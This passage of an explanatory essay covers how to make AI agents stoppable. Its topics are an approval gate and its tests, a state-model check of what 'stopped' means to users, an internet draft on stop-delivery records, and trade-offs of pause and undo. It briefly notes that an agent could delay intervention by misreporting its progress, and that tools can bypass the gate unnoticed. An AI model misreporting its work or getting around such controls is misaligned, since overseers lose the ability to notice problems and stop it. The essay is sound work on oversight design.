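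With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 runs with language models had an effect during the approval pause. The gate also blocked every failure Khan had found in the six frameworks. In 20 customer-service tasks, it let through all 20 legitimate changes the agent submitted, with a typical delay of about a millisecond. Khan designed both the gate and its tests, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

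All of this depends on complete mediation, the assumption that every action with outside consequences goes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, stops won't work on that tool, and nobody gets a warning. Python tools can all share the same 22 lines of connecting code, but finding every tool in a large program that needs this code may take much more work.

The operating system can expose this mistake by letting the tools connect only to the gate. A tool that a developer forgot to route through the gate then produces an error instead of sending the email. The guarantee depends on the operating system and the gate, which is safer than depending on every developer's memory. Khan tested this restriction for network connections, and separately tested restrictions on writing files and on other ways for programs on one computer to communicate.

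### Checking what "stopped" means to the user

Khan's proofs don't cover what the user believes. An invented example shows how to check those beliefs by running a model of the agent alongside a model of its user, as Rushby did with the MD-88's autopilot.

The agent has four states: running, paused, stopping and stopped. The display always shows the current state. A tool call can start a background task, such as uploading a folder, that continues after the call ends.

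| Event | When it can happen | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call starts a background task | Running, paused or stopping | The task is active |
| The background task finishes | Whenever it is active | The task is no longer active |
| User presses pause | Running | The agent is paused |
| User presses resume | Paused | The agent is running |
| User presses stop | Running or paused | The agent is stopping |
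| The last tool call ends | Stopping | The agent is stopped |

Pausing prevents new tool calls but lets the current one finish, so a background task can still start while the agent is paused or stopping.

The user model is simpler. When the display shows "stopped", the user believes that nothing is running. In every other state, they believe that something may be. The rule to check is therefore

user believes nothing is running → no background task is active

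The arrow points only one way, because expecting activity that isn't there does little harm. The agent has four states and the background task two, which gives eight combinations, few enough to search by hand. The search soon finds a violation:

| Step | Display | Background task | User believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Running | None | Something may be running |
| A tool call starts an upload | Running | Active | Something may be running |
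| User presses stop | Stopping | Active | Something may be running |
| The last tool call ends | Stopped | Active | Nothing is running |

The obvious repair is to end any background task as soon as the user presses stop. A second search shows that this isn't enough:

| Step | Display | Background task | User believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Running | None | Something may be running |
| User presses stop | Stopping | None | Something may be running |
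| The tool call in progress starts an upload | Stopping | Active | Something may be running |
| The last tool call ends | Stopped | Active | Nothing is running |

The agent ended its background tasks too early, while a tool call could still start another. In the next design, it ends background tasks again after the last tool call has ended and before the display changes to "stopped". The search now reaches every combination except "stopped" with an active task, seven of the eight, so the rule holds.

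But an agent that never stopped would also satisfy this rule. If a tool call hangs, the display stays on "stopping" forever, and the user never forms the false belief. The designer has to check separately that the agent always reaches "stopped", and this design fails that check. It would pass both checks if the framework forcibly ended the tool call, and everything the call had started, after five seconds.

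The result depends on the model's assumption that ending a task is a single event that always succeeds. In practice, a Python framework can't force a worker thread to stop, and it may have no control over an upload that another company's server has taken over. A gate like Khan's avoids this problem by letting the thread run but blocking its effects. "Stopped" would then mean that no further effects can get past the gate, although something may still be running. The display should explain this, because a user who notices the computer's fan could think that the stop had failed.

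### Did the stop arrive?

When an agent's work is spread over several computers, the display can only be as accurate as the reports it gets from them. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, September 2026) proposes rules for these reports. It is an internet draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, the organisation that develops internet standards, and it may never become a standard.

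Abak separates events that software often combines under one word, such as "stopped". Someone decides to stop the agent, a program sends the instruction, and each computer that must act on the instruction receives it, then applies or refuses it. Finally, somebody may observe whether the activity has ended. Evidence that one event happened doesn't prove that the next one did, so a record that the instruction was sent doesn't show that it arrived.

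The draft requires a separate record for each target and at least four possible outcomes: applied, refused, no effect and unknown. For example, stopping an agent that works in three places would produce three records.

| Target | Received the stop? | Reported outcome | What someone observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's laptop | Yes | Applied | No tool calls for 30 seconds |
| Cloud server | Yes | Applied | One more database change |
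| Another company's agent | No record | None | Nothing, because nobody checked |

Software that needed only one confirmation would show "stopped". Under the draft, the laptop's report proves nothing about the other targets, and the cloud server's report is only a claim until somebody checks it. The third agent hasn't replied, but that doesn't show it missed the instruction, because its reply may be late or lost. At most, the display could accurately show "stopped on the laptop, not confirmed elsewhere".

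This matters more as the number of targets grows. If each of ten targets independently applies 99% of stops, about one stop in ten will fail on at least one target.

The records can't show that the list of targets is complete. A helper agent that nobody listed won't appear as missing, just as a tool that bypasses the gate goes unnoticed. The draft also doesn't define "stop", so a target that finishes its current job first could accurately report that it applied the instruction. Even good delivery records need a definition like the one above.

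### Pause, redirect, cancel or undo

Some developers are replacing the single stop button with a range of responses. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework recommends limiting how fast the agent can use its tools when the problem is minor, then cutting off its access to sensitive resources, and shutting the agent down permanently only in critical cases. Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions so that people can undo each group as a unit.

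A reversible pause is especially useful when it isn't clear whether someone meant to stop the agent. Suppose, in another invented example, that ignoring a real stop causes a loss of 1,000 units, an unnecessary shutdown causes a loss of 50 units of work, and pausing to ask causes a loss of 1 unit. Let q be the probability that the signal is a real stop.

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore the signal | 1,000 · q |
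| Pause and ask | 1 |
| Shut down | 50 · (1 − q) |

If the agent can only ignore the signal or shut down, it should ignore signals with a q below about 4.8%. If it can also pause, it should ignore only those below 0.1%, pause for those between 0.1% and 98%, and shut down without asking above 98%. A pause that causes little disruption therefore lets the agent react to much weaker evidence, such as an unclear word in a voice call.

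The calculation assumes that a pause halts the agent as completely as a shutdown and that resuming does no harm. Khan's results cast doubt on both assumptions. All five frameworks with an approval pause let other actions take effect during the pause, and two repeated finished work when they resumed. If a pause leads the agent to send a customer the same invoice twice, it does more than one unit of harm.

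An agent can undo only some of its actions. It can restore a deleted file if it kept a copy, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read, and it may be able to cancel a bank payment only until the money moves. Undoing can also fail halfway, and a user who presses stop while the agent is restoring files needs to know whether it will finish. Pausing before an action is therefore more reliable than undoing it later.

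Each extra response also gives the user more to remember. In the example above, the agent has four states and accepts three commands, which makes 12 combinations. Adding "redirect" and "undo", each with its own state, makes 30. Most combinations should probably do nothing, but the designer has to decide on each, and the user has to know what to expect. For example, the designer has to decide whether "undo" reverses the last action or the whole task, and whether pressing "pause" during an undo leaves the files half restored.

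The search can reveal some of this confusion. Suppose the user also believes that nothing is running while the agent is paused. The design that passed both checks now fails if a tool call starts an upload and the user then presses pause. The designer can make pausing suspend background tasks or change the display to "paused, upload continuing", although users can misunderstand any words added to the display.

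A compromise is to offer the milder responses alongside a stop button that does the same thing in every state, as the machinery standard requires of an emergency stop. People who work with the agent every day can learn to pause and redirect it, while someone in a hurry needs to know only the stop button.

### What such proofs can't cover

A proof about a gate reveals little about the model behind it. This is partly a strength, because Khan's proofs allow the agent to submit any actions in any order. They hold for a confused model as well as a careful one, as long as it can't get around the gate. An instruction to the model offers no such guarantee. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that telling an agent not to do something makes the action less likely but doesn't prevent it.

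Engineers also can't verify the model's behaviour in advance as they can the gate's, because the same agent may carry out the same task differently each time. Kaptein and colleagues also show why checking actions one at a time isn't enough. Reading a confidential database and sending an email may each be fine, but an agent that does one after the other may be leaking secrets. A gate that checks each action separately would release both while working exactly as proved. To prevent the leak, someone has to think of a rule that takes earlier actions into account.

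A proof that the stop button works doesn't show that anyone will press it in time. The person first has to notice the problem, and an agent can delay that by misreporting its progress, without tampering with the gate. A gate that carries out people's decisions perfectly also gives them little protection if they approve nearly every request, as Claude Code's users do.

The proof also doesn't cover what the person intended. Khan's gate accepts a decision only if it carries a code made with a secret key, which prevents strangers from forging approvals. But an approval clicked by mistake carries a valid code too, so the gate can't distinguish it from a deliberate one, and it treats every decision as final.

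An accidental approval can do more damage than an accidental cancellation. After a cancellation, the gate refuses everything else from that run, so the person has to start a new one and may lose some work. An approval can release a payment that nobody can recover. Cancelling should therefore be easier than approving, just as a factory machine should be easier to stop than to start. One press should be enough to cancel a run, but approving a large payment should take a more deliberate step, such as typing the amount.
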